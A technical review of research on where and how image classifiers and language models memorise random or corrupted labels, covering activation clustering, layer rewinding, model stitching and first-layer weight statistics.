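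Nguyen and colleagues found that the more a network memorised wrong labels, the more loosely it clustered test images. They trained networks to distinguish two classes with between 2.5% and 40% of the labels corrupted, and measured memorisation by how far the activations of corrupted training images had moved from the mean of the test images in their class. They attribute the looser clustering to the network having to send similar images to distant points, which makes it less able to treat similar images consistently. Because the finding is about test images, it is compatible with tight clusters of training images.

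For a fully random-label network, strong test collapse has no meaning, because no label is correct for a new image.

### What agreement with a random label proves

Suppose we take a held-out image and draw a random label for it. The label is independent of the image, and also of the weights, since training never used it. It must therefore be independent of anything computed from the two, including the image's activations and its cluster. For every cluster and every label k,

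P(label = k | cluster) = 1/K

The same reasoning applies to training images in an untrained network, whose weights owe nothing to the labels. It fails only when the labels have helped to set the weights:

| Images and labels | Network | Expected match between clusters and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, assigned labels | Untrained | Chance |
| Training images, assigned labels | Trained on those labels | Can exceed chance |
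| Training images, a new random draw | Trained on the assigned labels | Chance |
| Held-out images, a new random draw | Trained on the assigned labels | Chance |

Researchers can check an experiment by naming each of ten clusters after its most common training label, then measuring how often the random labels of 10,000 held-out images match the names of their clusters. The expected rate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A rate of 12% would be strong evidence of a mistake, such as labels that were not independent of the images.

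Becker and colleagues ran a related check by reshuffling the random labels every epoch. Accuracy on those labels stayed near chance. After each reshuffle, the new labels were independent of the network's current weights, so nothing the network had stored about the old labels could help it predict the new ones.

The argument doesn't hold for true labels, because even an untrained layer's clusters could match them better than chance. So clusters that match the labels are clearer evidence that a network has fitted its labels when those labels are random.

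The clusters prove that the network has fitted the labels of its training images. Specifying one of ten equally likely labels takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so a network that returns all 50,000 labels correctly must hold about 166,000 bits of information about the assignment in its weights. But a training accuracy of 100% already proves this, so the clusters add little further evidence.

The last-layer clusters also don't show how the network produces the labels. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* notes that infinitely many networks can have the same collapsed activations on a training set and still perform differently on new data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that when networks were trained on true labels, the weights of their inner layers had low rank, meaning that these layers passed on only a few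 independent combinations of their inputs. The rank was much higher in networks trained on random labels. Two networks could therefore have the same clusters in the last layer but produce them in quite different ways.

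## Where in the network the grouping changes from appearance to label

In image classifiers that have fitted random labels, activations usually begin to group by assigned label only in the last few layers. The most detailed measurement of this comes from networks trained with half their labels randomised, and a study with fully random labels is consistent with it. However, removing the stored labels by changing a network's weights often requires altering layers throughout the network.

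### A network with half its labels randomised

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. They shuffled the labels of half the images and trained until the network had fitted more than 99% of its labels or 1,000 epochs had passed. They then compared four sets of examples:

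| Set | Images | Label in training | Label in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | The half with intact labels | True class | True class |
| Permuted | The half with shuffled labels | Random | Random |
| Restored | The same images as the permuted set | Random | True class |
| Test | Held-out images | None | True class |

The permuted and restored sets contain the same images, so their activations are identical and only the labels used to group them differ. Comparing the two sets shows whether a layer places an image near images with the same random label or near images of the same true class.

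For each set, they drew 50 images per label and treated the activations for each label as a cloud of points, which they call a manifold. Manifold capacity measures how many clouds per dimension a layer can hold before flat boundaries can no longer separate them. The test is whether a flat boundary can separate the clouds when each whole cloud is randomly assigned to one of two sides. For P clouds in N dimensions, the capacity is the ratio P/N at which such a boundary exists for about half of the assignments.

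If a label has nothing to do with the activations, its cloud is 50 scattered points. By Cover's theorem, about 2N scattered points can be separated in N dimensions. That is 2N/50 clouds, so the capacity is at least about 0.04. If each cloud shrank to a single point, the capacity would rise to about 2. Stephenson and colleagues also measured the clouds' radius (their size) and dimension (roughly the number of directions in which they spread). Both measures depend only on the parts of a cloud that constrain a separating boundary. Smaller clouds that spread in fewer directions are easier to separate.

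At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the capacity of the permuted set was close to its lowest possible value in every layer. The capacity of the restored set rose with depth, as it did for the test set, although the network was being trained to give the restored images other labels. The network even assigned many of them their true class. By the end of training, the capacity of the permuted set had risen sharply, but only from the second-to-last convolutional layer onwards. In the same layers, the permuted clouds shrank and spread in fewer directions, while the restored set lost some of its earlier capacity. The geometry of the early layers had hardly changed.

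The early grouping in this experiment is by true class, so it reflects appearance only as far as images of one class look alike.

The change also came late in the other two convolutional networks. It occurred in the final two layers measured in ResNet18 and, more weakly, in the final three in AlexNet. But in a five-layer fully connected network trained on synthetic data, the capacity of the permuted set began to rise after the second layer. The sharp, late change may therefore be typical of convolutional networks trained on photographs rather than deep networks in general.

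These results are all at 50% corruption. An appendix gives the capacity of the first, middle and last layers for corruption degrees between 0 and 100%, and reports that the trends hold over a wide range. The permuted set's capacity stays near the floor in the first and middle layers, and rises well above it in the last layer of VGG-16 and ResNet18. The appendix doesn't separately discuss 100% corruption, where the unpermuted set is empty and there are no correctly labelled training images to compare against.

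### Rewinding a single layer

If the last layers do most of the memorising, changing only those layers should undo it. Stephenson and colleagues tested this on the fully trained VGG-16 by returning only one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch. Rewinding the last convolutional layer brought the network's test accuracy to more than 90% of that of the best network obtained by stopping training early. In ResNet18, rewinding the final layer worked best when they restored its untrained weights from epoch 0.

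The experiment shows that the rest of the network still has most of what is needed to recognise true classes. It is weaker evidence about where the random labels are stored, because a network may need several layers to produce a stored label, and resetting any one of them could be enough to prevent that.

The same experiment can't work on a random-label network. Its test accuracy is at chance throughout training, so there is no earlier state with better accuracy to return to. A researcher could still rewind a layer and count how many assigned labels the network no longer predicts, but the result would apply only to the training images.

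### Why correct labels come first

Stephenson and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why networks learn correct labels before random ones. Take the weight that connects unit j of the last hidden layer to the score for label k. If the labels are equally common and the network starts by giving them all about the same probability, the gradient of the loss for this weight is approximately

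average of p(k)(h_j − m_j) − average of [y = k](h_j − m_j)

Here h_j is the unit's activation for an image, m_j is its mean over all images, and [y = k] is 1 for images with training label k and 0 for the others. The argument then has three steps:

1. The first average doesn't involve the labels. At the start of training, p(k) is nearly the same for every image, and deviations from a mean add up to zero, so this term almost vanishes.
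2. In the second average, correctly labelled images reinforce each other. If pictures of one class tend to activate unit j more than average, their deviations have the same sign and add up.
3. Images that share a random label are a random sample of all images. Some activate the unit more than average and some less, so their deviations mostly cancel.

Suppose each CIFAR-100 label has 250 correctly labelled images and 250 randomly labelled ones, and that activations vary between images with a standard deviation of 1. The mean activation of the 250 randomly labelled images typically differs from the overall mean by about 1/√250, or 0.06. If the mean for the correctly labelled images differs by 0.5 (an invented figure), they contribute about eight times as much to the gradient.

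Stephenson and colleagues extend the argument to the other layers by treating the network as approximately linear while its weights are small. Consistent with this, they found that early in training the label-dependent part of the gradient was much larger for unpermuted examples than for permuted ones.

However, the argument explains only when a network memorises. The cancellation occurs in every layer, so it does not explain why random labels are memorised in the last ones. Stephenson and colleagues also could not attribute the pattern to small gradients in the early layers, because those gradients were not small until well after memorisation. They list this as a puzzle for further work. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* likewise uses the cancellation to explain the stages of training.

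Much of the argument also fails when every label is random, because the proof that correct labels dominate requires a corruption degree below 100%. With 500 randomly labelled images per label, the typical mean deviation is 1/√500, or about 0.045. These chance differences between the groups are small, but they are now the only signal about the labels, so the network has to learn from them.

The cancellation should therefore slow the start of training, which fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that the loss takes longer to begin falling with random labels. It gives no reason to expect the early layers to learn anything general. If they do, the cause must be something else, such as the alignment of first-layer weights with the images.

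### Earlier comparisons with fully random labels

Before 2021, researchers mostly compared a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels. This avoids mixing correct and random labels, but the early studies measured quite different things.

Arpit and colleagues used two measures that treat the network as a whole, so neither locates memorisation in a particular layer. First, they searched around each held-out image for a slightly altered version that would change the network's answer. Such versions were much more common for a convolutional network trained on noise, in either the images or the labels, than for one trained on real data, which means its decision boundaries passed close to more of the images. Second, they estimated how strongly each training example influenced the loss later in training. Only some examples had a large influence when the data were real digits,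 but almost all did when the inputs were random. The closest they came to evidence about a particular layer was a display of the first-layer filters of a network trained on random labels, which they took as support for the idea that it uses patterns shared between images.

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, provide the most direct evidence on fully random labels. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, once with true labels and once with random ones. At each layer they then fitted three simple classifiers, two that draw flat boundaries and one that takes a vote among an image's 30 nearest neighbours. Accuracy improved gradually with depth when the labels were true, whereas memorisation of random labels appeared only in the last layers.

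The nearest-neighbour classifier is especially relevant to clusters because its vote can succeed only if images with the same label lie close together. The result also shows that label groups can appear in late layers even when all the training labels are random.

Cohen and colleagues found that once the network had fitted all its random labels, its output probabilities on the training images became almost identical to those of the nearest-neighbour vote, but the two became less similar on test images.

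*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, 2018) compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of units in one network that rise and fall together with combinations in another. Networks that generalised converged to more similar activations than networks that memorised. Low similarity shows that two memorising networks have arranged the images differently, but not whether either has grouped them by label. Stephenson and colleagues cite this work as the source of the earlier expectation that memorisation would increase gradually with depth.

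Ansuini and colleagues (2019) studied intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where a layer's activations lie. A layer with 512 units has an intrinsic dimension much smaller than 512 if its activations lie close to a curved surface. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) list this paper with those of Cohen and Morcos as comparisons with randomised labels that pointed to the deeper layers.

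*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Rügamer, 2026) gives reason to treat that evidence with caution. It shows that the usual estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions, and proves that they don't track the true intrinsic dimension from layer to layer. Estimates may still differ reliably between networks trained on true and random labels, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their intrinsic dimensions differ. Stephenson and colleagues measured a different kind of dimension, defined by the boundaries that separate the clouds, so the objection doesn't apply directly to their results.

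### Where labels become visible and which weights produce them

A layer can be the first to show label clusters without storing any information about the labels. In an invented example, a network has memorised one of two labels for each of 1,000 images. An early layer gives every image two values, a and b, each 0 or 1. A deep layer outputs the label, which is 0 if a and b are equal and 1 if they differ.

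| Images | a | b | Deep layer's output | Assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 250 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 250 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 250 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |

In the early layer, k-means with two clusters divides the images by a or by b, and each cluster contains equal numbers of A and B. No flat boundary separates the labels either. With four clusters, each would contain only one label, which is another reason to try several values of k. In the deep layer, two clusters match the labels perfectly.

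But the deep layer only compares two values, a and b. If the experimenter drew new labels, the network could fit them by changing a and b for the images whose labels changed, without changing the deep layer. The early weights hold everything specific to the images, even though the label clusters appear only at the end of the network.

Conversely, a layer may show tight label clusters only because it passes on groups that an earlier layer formed. Resetting and retraining that layer might then do no lasting damage.

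Real networks are more complicated, but their weights and activations can also change at different times. In Stephenson and colleagues' VGG-16, the early layers' weights took longer to settle than the deep layers', even though the geometry of the early layers' activations changed little during memorisation. To find out which weights a network needs for its memorised labels, researchers have to change the weights and check which labels it then gets wrong.

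### Changing the weights of image classifiers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the belief that memorisation happens in the last few layers. They trained two sizes of ResNet and a vision transformer on three image datasets, usually with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class.

They first looked at which examples drove the changes in each layer. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as all the other images together. While the network was memorising, the gradients from correct and wrong labels pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer, with cosines below −0.75 most of the time. This is consistent with the cancellation argument, which concerns the start of training, when the gradients from wrong labels mostly cancel each other.

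Maini and colleagues also rewound single layers to their weights from earlier in training. Accuracy on the mislabelled images stayed below 20% until epoch 30, so weights from before then should contain little of the memorised information. But networks with one layer rewound to those weights still gave the wrong labels they had memorised. Rewinding the final layers had little effect, and the layers that mattered most varied between architectures.

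This seems to conflict with the rewinding result in VGG-16, but Stephenson and colleagues measured accuracy on new images, whereas Maini and colleagues measured how many wrong training labels the network still reproduced. A network could improve on new images after a change to one layer and still reproduce many of its memorised labels. The experiments also used different networks, datasets and degrees of corruption.

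One test reset a single layer to its initial weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retraining did not include those images, so the other layers must have held the information needed to reproduce the wrong labels.

The test can show only that a layer is redundant. If the network doesn't recover the labels, retraining may have led it to a different solution. In one case on handwritten digits, accuracy on mislabelled images passed 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

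Maini and colleagues then searched for the smallest number of units whose removal would change the network's answer for a given image. In convolutional layers, they removed whole channels, each consisting of one filter's outputs across the image. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, so memorised labels depended on relatively few units. For both kinds of image, the critical units were spread over several layers, mostly the same ones, rather than concentrated at the end of the network.

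It is unclear how much of this holds for a random-label network. The retraining test depends on correctly labelled images, and such a network has none. Researchers could retrain a layer on some of the randomly labelled images and test it on the rest, but the layer would have to learn a large new set of arbitrary labels. With 10% corruption, a network may be able to store its exceptions in a few spare units, but a random-label network can't do this because every image is an exception.

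Networks can also memorise when trained without labels. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) reports strongly memorising units throughout these networks, including in the first layers. Memorisation tended to increase with depth, but the layer that memorised most wasn't always the last.

### Language models

Dankers and Titov fine-tuned four pretrained language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. They first tested their methods on models in which training on the noisy task could change only two chosen layers, so they knew where the memorised labels had to be. Retraining layers, or swapping them with layers from a model trained on the correct labels, identified the right place almost every time. For two other methods, one based on gradients and one on probes, the top-ranked layer was correct only a little over 60% of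 the time. Probes read activations, so this is direct evidence that a layer's activations are an imperfect guide to where training has stored information.

In the main experiments, changing any single layer usually made a model lose fewer than 15% of its wrong labels. In the two cases Dankers and Titov describe in most detail, losing all of them required changing seven to ten layers. Early layers mattered more than late ones on average, contrary to the usual view from image classification.

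To see why, they drew a line between the centres of two classes in each layer and tracked where the mislabelled examples fell along it. The examples moved gradually from their original class towards the assigned one, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers with layers from the correctly trained model stopped this movement in every task. Replacing the top six stopped it in only a few tasks, probably because the examples had already moved too far.

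The better a language model generalised on a task, the later in the network its mislabelled examples crossed over to the assigned class, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across all models and tasks. This correlation is a poor basis for predicting where an image classifier trained on random labels stores those labels. If the trend held for fully random labels, where nothing generalises, memorisation would happen very early in the network, but Cohen and colleagues found label groups late in image classifiers. Their study is also hard to compare with the language-model results, because their networks started from random weights, while the language models already had useful features from pretraining, and because they measured activations rather than the effect of changing weights.

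### Combining layers from different networks

Another approach compares a network that has memorised labels with one that hasn't. *Understanding Memorization using Representation Similarity Analysis and Model Stitching*, from 2024, calls earlier findings about where memorisation occurs contradictory. It uses two methods to compare networks trained with different amounts of label noise.

One is centred kernel alignment, which *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) defines as

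similarity = |A_fg|² / (|A_ff| |A_gg|)

The two layers, f and g, process the same images. A_fg contains the covariance of each unit in f with each unit in g, and |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical layers score 1, and layers with no covariation score 0.

The other method, model stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, and measures how well the combination performs. In an example from *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its similarity score, but the trainable layer can learn to ignore them. Stitching can also show that one network's activations are better for a task than another's, whereas a similarity score shows only that they differ. However, the stitching result depends on the task.

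*Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta and Saha, 2026) used stitching to compare networks trained on partly wrong labels with networks trained on correct ones, across four architectures and three image datasets. Removing the effects of label noise from the early layers could drastically reduce memorisation and improve generalisation. When the early layers were noisy but the deeper ones were clean, the network couldn't memorise perfectly. Gupta and Saha conclude that deeper layers contribute most to memorisation. Their results also show that early layers matter a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers learn only general features and that memorisation happens only in the last layers.

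### Reading random labels at different depths

Becker and colleagues separated the two questions differently, using random labels that the network never learned. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer on the true labels of ImageNet and attached a small output layer, or prediction head, after every layer. They also gave each image one of 100,000 random labels, so that about 13 images shared each label. Only the heads learned from these random labels, so a head could succeed only if the network's activations already made individual images easy to distinguish.

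Using the first layer's activations, the head got almost none of the random labels right. Accuracy rose with depth and reached about 70% at the end of the network. The first layer's activations still contain much of the detail that distinguishes one image from another, but a single output layer cannot use it in that form. Later layers make this detail easier to use, even though the network is learning to recognise general categories.

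This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' finding that random labels appear late, but the heads don't measure label clusters. Nothing in training pushed the network to move images with the same random label closer together. The heads' results also depend on their capacity. In a test with only ten random labels, adding a sufficiently wide hidden layer to the head let it recover many more of the labels from the same network.

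Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the head on the last layer predicted a random label correctly. Accuracy dropped in the last three layers but rose in layers 2 to 6. They suggest that the network had started turning image-specific features into class information earlier, out of reach of the penalised head. Penalising all 12 heads suppressed the random labels everywhere, though some memorisation may have continued inside the layers, between heads.

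Maini and colleagues had already shown that an experimenter can choose where a network memorises. In each layer of a ResNet, they kept some channels active for every image and reserved a small set of others for each image. After training on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the network fitted 99.3% of the wrong labels. When they switched off the reserved channels, this fell to 3.1%, while accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell only from 99.9% to 90.8%. Test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Ordinary training tends to make labels visible late in an image classifier, but changing the training method can move the memorised information elsewhere.

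## What the network learns about images when the labels carry no information

In the early layers of a network trained on random labels, images that look alike cluster together. These clusters may have existed before training, because the images already resembled each other, or the network may have learned them from the pixels while fitting the labels. Comparing the same layer before and after training can distinguish these explanations.

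### Similarity that survives random weights

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) explain in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* why even an untrained layer keeps similar images together. They prove that a wide enough random layer roughly preserves the geometry of its inputs if the inputs have few underlying degrees of freedom.

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels. For two images x and y, the difference between their sums is the same weighted sum applied to x − y. A single unit may miss the difference by chance, but over many units the squared differences add up to roughly the squared distance between the images. ReLU then sets the negative sums to zero, which shortens the distance by an amount that depends on the angle θ between x and y, in radians:

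expected squared distance = ½|x − y|² − |x||y|(sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

For images scaled to length 1, the formula gives these distances:

| Angle between the images | Distance before the layer | Distance after the layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Suppose two beach photographs are 30° apart, and a forest photograph is 90° from both. The forest is 2.7 times as far from each beach as the beaches are from each other. After the random layer, the ratio is still 2.4, so k-means with two clusters would still put the beaches together.

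*Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (Gulcu and Güngör, 2019) corrected the sign in the formula from plus to minus. Using the plus sign, Giryes and colleagues had concluded that random layers pull similar images together more strongly than dissimilar ones, which would make the layers useful classifiers before any training. With the minus sign, the largest distances shrink the most, so a random layer keeps the existing groups but blurs them slightly.

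The blurring builds up with depth. Under the usual scaling of the weights, which keeps the lengths of the activations constant, the formula in *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) gives the new angle as

cos(new θ) = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

Ten such layers reduce an angle of 90° to 29° and an angle of 30° to 19°. The more similar pair is still closer, but the larger angle is now about 1.6 times the smaller one, down from three times. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes how the angles approach zero in very deep random networks. Inheritance therefore explains groups in early layers better than groups in deep ones.

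These formulas apply to fully connected layers and start from distances between pixel values, which only roughly match visual similarity. Shifting a striped pattern sideways by one stripe can change nearly every pixel, though a person would hardly notice.

### Patch statistics in the first layer

The main evidence that training adds something concerns the first layer's weights and comes from *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, by Hartmut Maennel and colleagues. In a convolutional network, each first-layer filter takes a small patch of the image, for example 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so patches vary much more in some directions than in others. In one direction, all 27 numbers rise together, which makes the patch brighter.

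The covariance matrix of a set of image patches records how much each pixel value varies and how each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. Maennel and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for 5-by-5 patches from two separate sets of 30,000 CIFAR-10 images. The cosine between matching eigenvectors from the two sets was above 0.975, so these directions are a regularity that also holds for photographs outside the set used to compute them.

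Their proposition is that after training on random labels, the covariance of the first-layer weights has the same eigenvectors as the covariance of the inputs. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction. The proof relies on symmetry, which is easiest to follow when each input has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that vary independently by different amounts:

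1. Reverse the sign of x₁ in every input and leave the labels alone. Because the labels are random, the new dataset is exactly as probable as the old one.
2. Reverse the first weight, w₁, of every first-layer unit. The new starting weights are also as probable as the old ones.
3. The first layer uses the inputs only through sums of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, in which the two reversals cancel. The outputs and the loss stay the same, so gradient descent takes the same steps in mirror image.
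4. Every possible set of final weights is therefore as probable as its mirror image. The product w₁w₂ has the opposite sign in the mirror image, so its average is zero.

The two weights are then uncorrelated, so the axes of the inputs are also the axes of the weights. The full proof applies the same reasoning to every rotation and reflection that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. It works for any number of labels, any learning rate and any later layers. With true labels the first step can fail, because reversing x₁ might make a typical member of one class look like another class while it keeps its old label.

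However, the proposition is also true before training. Random starting weights vary equally in all directions, so any set of perpendicular directions counts as eigenvectors. Shared eigenvectors alone are therefore not evidence of learning. Training changes how much the weights vary along each direction.

Maennel and colleagues plotted the spread of the weights in each direction against the spread of the data in that direction. The curve rose and then fell, for both random and true labels. They suggest, without a formal argument, that directions with more variation learn faster, but that the network compensates when one direction would dominate the others. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026), which uses random-label training to adapt language models to images, describes the weights as aligning with the "most significant" directions of the data. The proposition doesn't imply this, because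 it doesn't determine which directions end up with the largest weights.

### Measuring alignment in real networks

Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, and neighbouring patches overlap, so Maennel and colleagues also measured how closely real filters fit the prediction. For filters with covariance Σ, their misalignment score is

sum over the data's eigenvectors v of [√((v · Σv)(v · Σ⁻¹v)) − 1]

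The score is zero when every v is also an eigenvector of Σ. Suppose the weights have variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, and the data's eigenvectors lie at 45° to those axes. For each eigenvector, the first factor is 2.5 and the second is 0.625. The square root of their product is 1.25, so each eigenvector adds 0.25 and the score is 0.5.

If both variances were equal, the score would be zero for any directions. A low score means little without a comparison, so Maennel and colleagues also scored the filters against randomly chosen perpendicular directions. In a small network with 256 filters, trained on CIFAR-10, the score stayed far lower for the data's directions than for random ones. A gap like this appears only if the weights have come to favour some directions and those directions match the data's.

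The gap also appeared with true labels. Maennel and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a patch of a few pixels is nearly independent of the image's class. The first layer therefore seems to learn much the same thing about patches whether the labels are true or random.

### Whether the learned weights help with other images

If a network has learned something general about photographs, its weights should help it learn from photographs it has never seen. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, each given one of five labels at random. They then replaced the output layer and trained the network on 25,000 other images, with either true labels or labels chosen at random from ten. In both cases it learned faster than a network trained from scratch.

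Part of such an advantage could come from larger weights. Training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge the weights, which changes the effective learning rate of the next task. Maennel and colleagues scaled each layer's weights back to their original size before the second stage, and the advantage remained.

They then tested whether the covariance was responsible. In a small convolutional network, they discarded the trained filters and drew new ones at random from a normal distribution with the same covariance. The new filters reproduced almost the whole advantage. Next they skipped random-label training altogether and built the filters from the eigenvectors of each layer's inputs. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when networks with such filters learned true labels:

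| Convolutional layers built from input statistics | Training, 100 steps | Test, 100 steps | Training, 1,000 steps | Test, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 | 58 | 53 |
| First | 34 | 33 | 61 | 55 |
| First two | 38 | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| All three | 41 | 40 | 68 | 56 |

With all three layers built this way, the network did as well as one that received its first three layers from random-label training. In this network, then, the useful part of what was learned from random labels was only variances and correlations, and the result can be explained without assuming that the network learned anything about objects.

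The same procedure can also slow later training, as it did when Maennel and colleagues used 50 random labels instead of five in the first stage of training VGG-16 and changed the scale of its starting weights. They attribute the harm to specialised units in the later layers. As soon as the second task began, many units in these layers started to output zero for nearly every image, which reduced the network's capacity. A ReLU unit in this state receives almost no gradient, so it can't easily recover. Widening the layer before the output reduced the harm in a smaller network.

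When the first stage helped VGG-16, it made training faster, but final test accuracy on true labels was lower than without that stage. Results from the wider experiments were also mixed. In one set on ImageNet, only ResNet18 benefited, and Maennel and colleagues hadn't rescaled its weights, so larger weights could explain the benefit.

Faster training on a second task is weak evidence that a network learned the statistics of photographs from the first. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network to fit random labels, first for images made of independent random pixels and then for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. Over a certain range, each epoch on random pixels saved more than one epoch on CIFAR-10. The network can't have learned the statistics of photographs from random pixels, which have no edges or textures and vary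 equally in every direction.

Yu and Guth also traced the benefit to particular weights, this time after pre-training on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The output layer's weights had grown 23.7-fold, and the layer contributed nothing once Yu and Guth scaled them back. This doesn't affect the VGG-16 result, because Maennel and colleagues had replaced the output layer. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and they still contributed after rescaling. Keeping only the covariance of these weights preserved some of that contribution, and discarding the covariance removed all of it. Covariance therefore matters in both studies, but it explains only part of the benefit, which can arise even when the images aren't photographs.

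### Random labels with augmented images

Most random-label experiments leave out data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) included it in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, using random crops, mirror images, colour changes and blends of two images. Each altered copy kept the random label of its original, and a blend got a matching blend of labels.

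Their network was a ResNet18 followed by a "projector", a small fully connected network that produces the output. To test the activations at the end of the ResNet18, they gave each held-out image the most common true class among its 20 nearest training images. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Before training | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
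| CIFAR-10 | 40.6 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 68.2 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 4.6 | 2.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 |

All the trained networks fitted every label of the original training images. Those trained with augmentation had memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels, but images of the same true class also lay close together in their activations, including images the networks had never seen. The random labels could be read only from activations in the projector.

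Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. When they gave every altered copy of an image its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, until the network couldn't fit them within 5,000 epochs. When all copies of an image share one label, the task is easier because the network can map the copies to nearly the same place and then memorise one label per image. To do that, it has to ignore cropping, mirroring and colour changes, which also helps it recognise true classes.

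The distance between two altered copies of an image, divided by the distance between different images, was 0.87 before training. After training on random labels, this ratio rose to 0.99 without augmentation and fell to 0.68 with augmentation.

One objection is that augmentation also teaches the network about the true classes, because the experimenter chooses changes that preserve them. For example, the training data show that a cat and its mirror image belong together. Maennel and colleagues left out augmentation for this reason.

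Anagnostidis and colleagues tested whether preserving the true class is enough. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and replaced the altered copies of each with other photographs of the same true class, all with the original's random label. Accuracy was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images, even though the replacements seem to reveal much more about the classes. Accuracy was low because nothing in the pixels shows which photographs belong to the same original. Each random label still covers a mixture of all ten classes, so the network again memorises unrelated pictures.

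The test shows that augmentation doesn't work by revealing class membership, but it doesn't answer the objection. The signal could still come from the resemblance between copies of one image. Anagnostidis and colleagues' own mathematics supports this. For squared-error loss, which they used in these experiments, the loss for one image with label y splits exactly into two parts:

loss = ½ × average squared distance between the outputs for two copies + |y − average output|²

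The first part contains no label. It rewards the network for giving all copies of an image the same output, and minimising it is a core part of some methods for learning from unlabelled images.

The experiment shows that a network can learn a great deal about images while memorising every label. But that knowledge came from the augmentation. An ordinary random-label network doesn't get that signal, so these results aren't evidence that its clusters reflect learned structure.

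### Weight matrices under true and random labels

David Yunis's thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* goes beyond the finding that inner layers have higher rank when a network is trained on random labels than on true ones.

Yunis also checked whether each layer responded most to the directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest. This alignment between neighbouring layers is different from the match between weights and data that Maennel and colleagues studied. In a fully connected network, the middle layers became aligned with both true and random labels, but with random labels they lost the alignment as training continued, while with true labels they kept it. A VGG network and an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, showed similar but weaker patterns, although the LSTM didn't fit all of its random labels.

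Yunis suggests that the low rank under true labels may come from structure that images of the same class share. Images given the same random label don't share this structure, so the network probably has to preserve more of the details that distinguish individual images. The brief alignment might mean that the network starts with a general solution and later replaces it with a memorised one. The results show that random labels affect weights in layers well before the output, but the labels may not change how an early layer groups images.

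### Comparing a layer with itself before training

Anagnostidis and colleagues made this comparison for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels and no augmentation. They again used the 20 nearest neighbours to predict the true classes of held-out images:

| Part of the network | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 36.9 | 34.3 |
| Second stage | 36.4 | 33.5 |
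| Third stage | 36.5 | 30.4 |
| Fourth stage | 36.2 | 14.9 |
| End of the ResNet18 | 40.2 | 12.4 |

The trained network's 34.3% in the first stage is more than three times chance, but it isn't evidence that the network learned something about the classes, because the untrained network did slightly better. On this measure, the early grouping comes entirely from the architecture and the images, and training only weakened it.

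*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for handwritten digits. A classifier predicted the true digits more accurately from the features of an untrained random layer than from those of a layer trained on random labels. The network had only one hidden layer, though, so unlike an early layer in a deep network, that layer had to both process the images and support the memorised labels.

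These results are compatible with those of Maennel and colleagues. Filters can adapt to the statistics of image patches and speed up later training without bringing images of the same class closer together. The adapted filters are learned structure, but they don't explain why the early layers group images by appearance.

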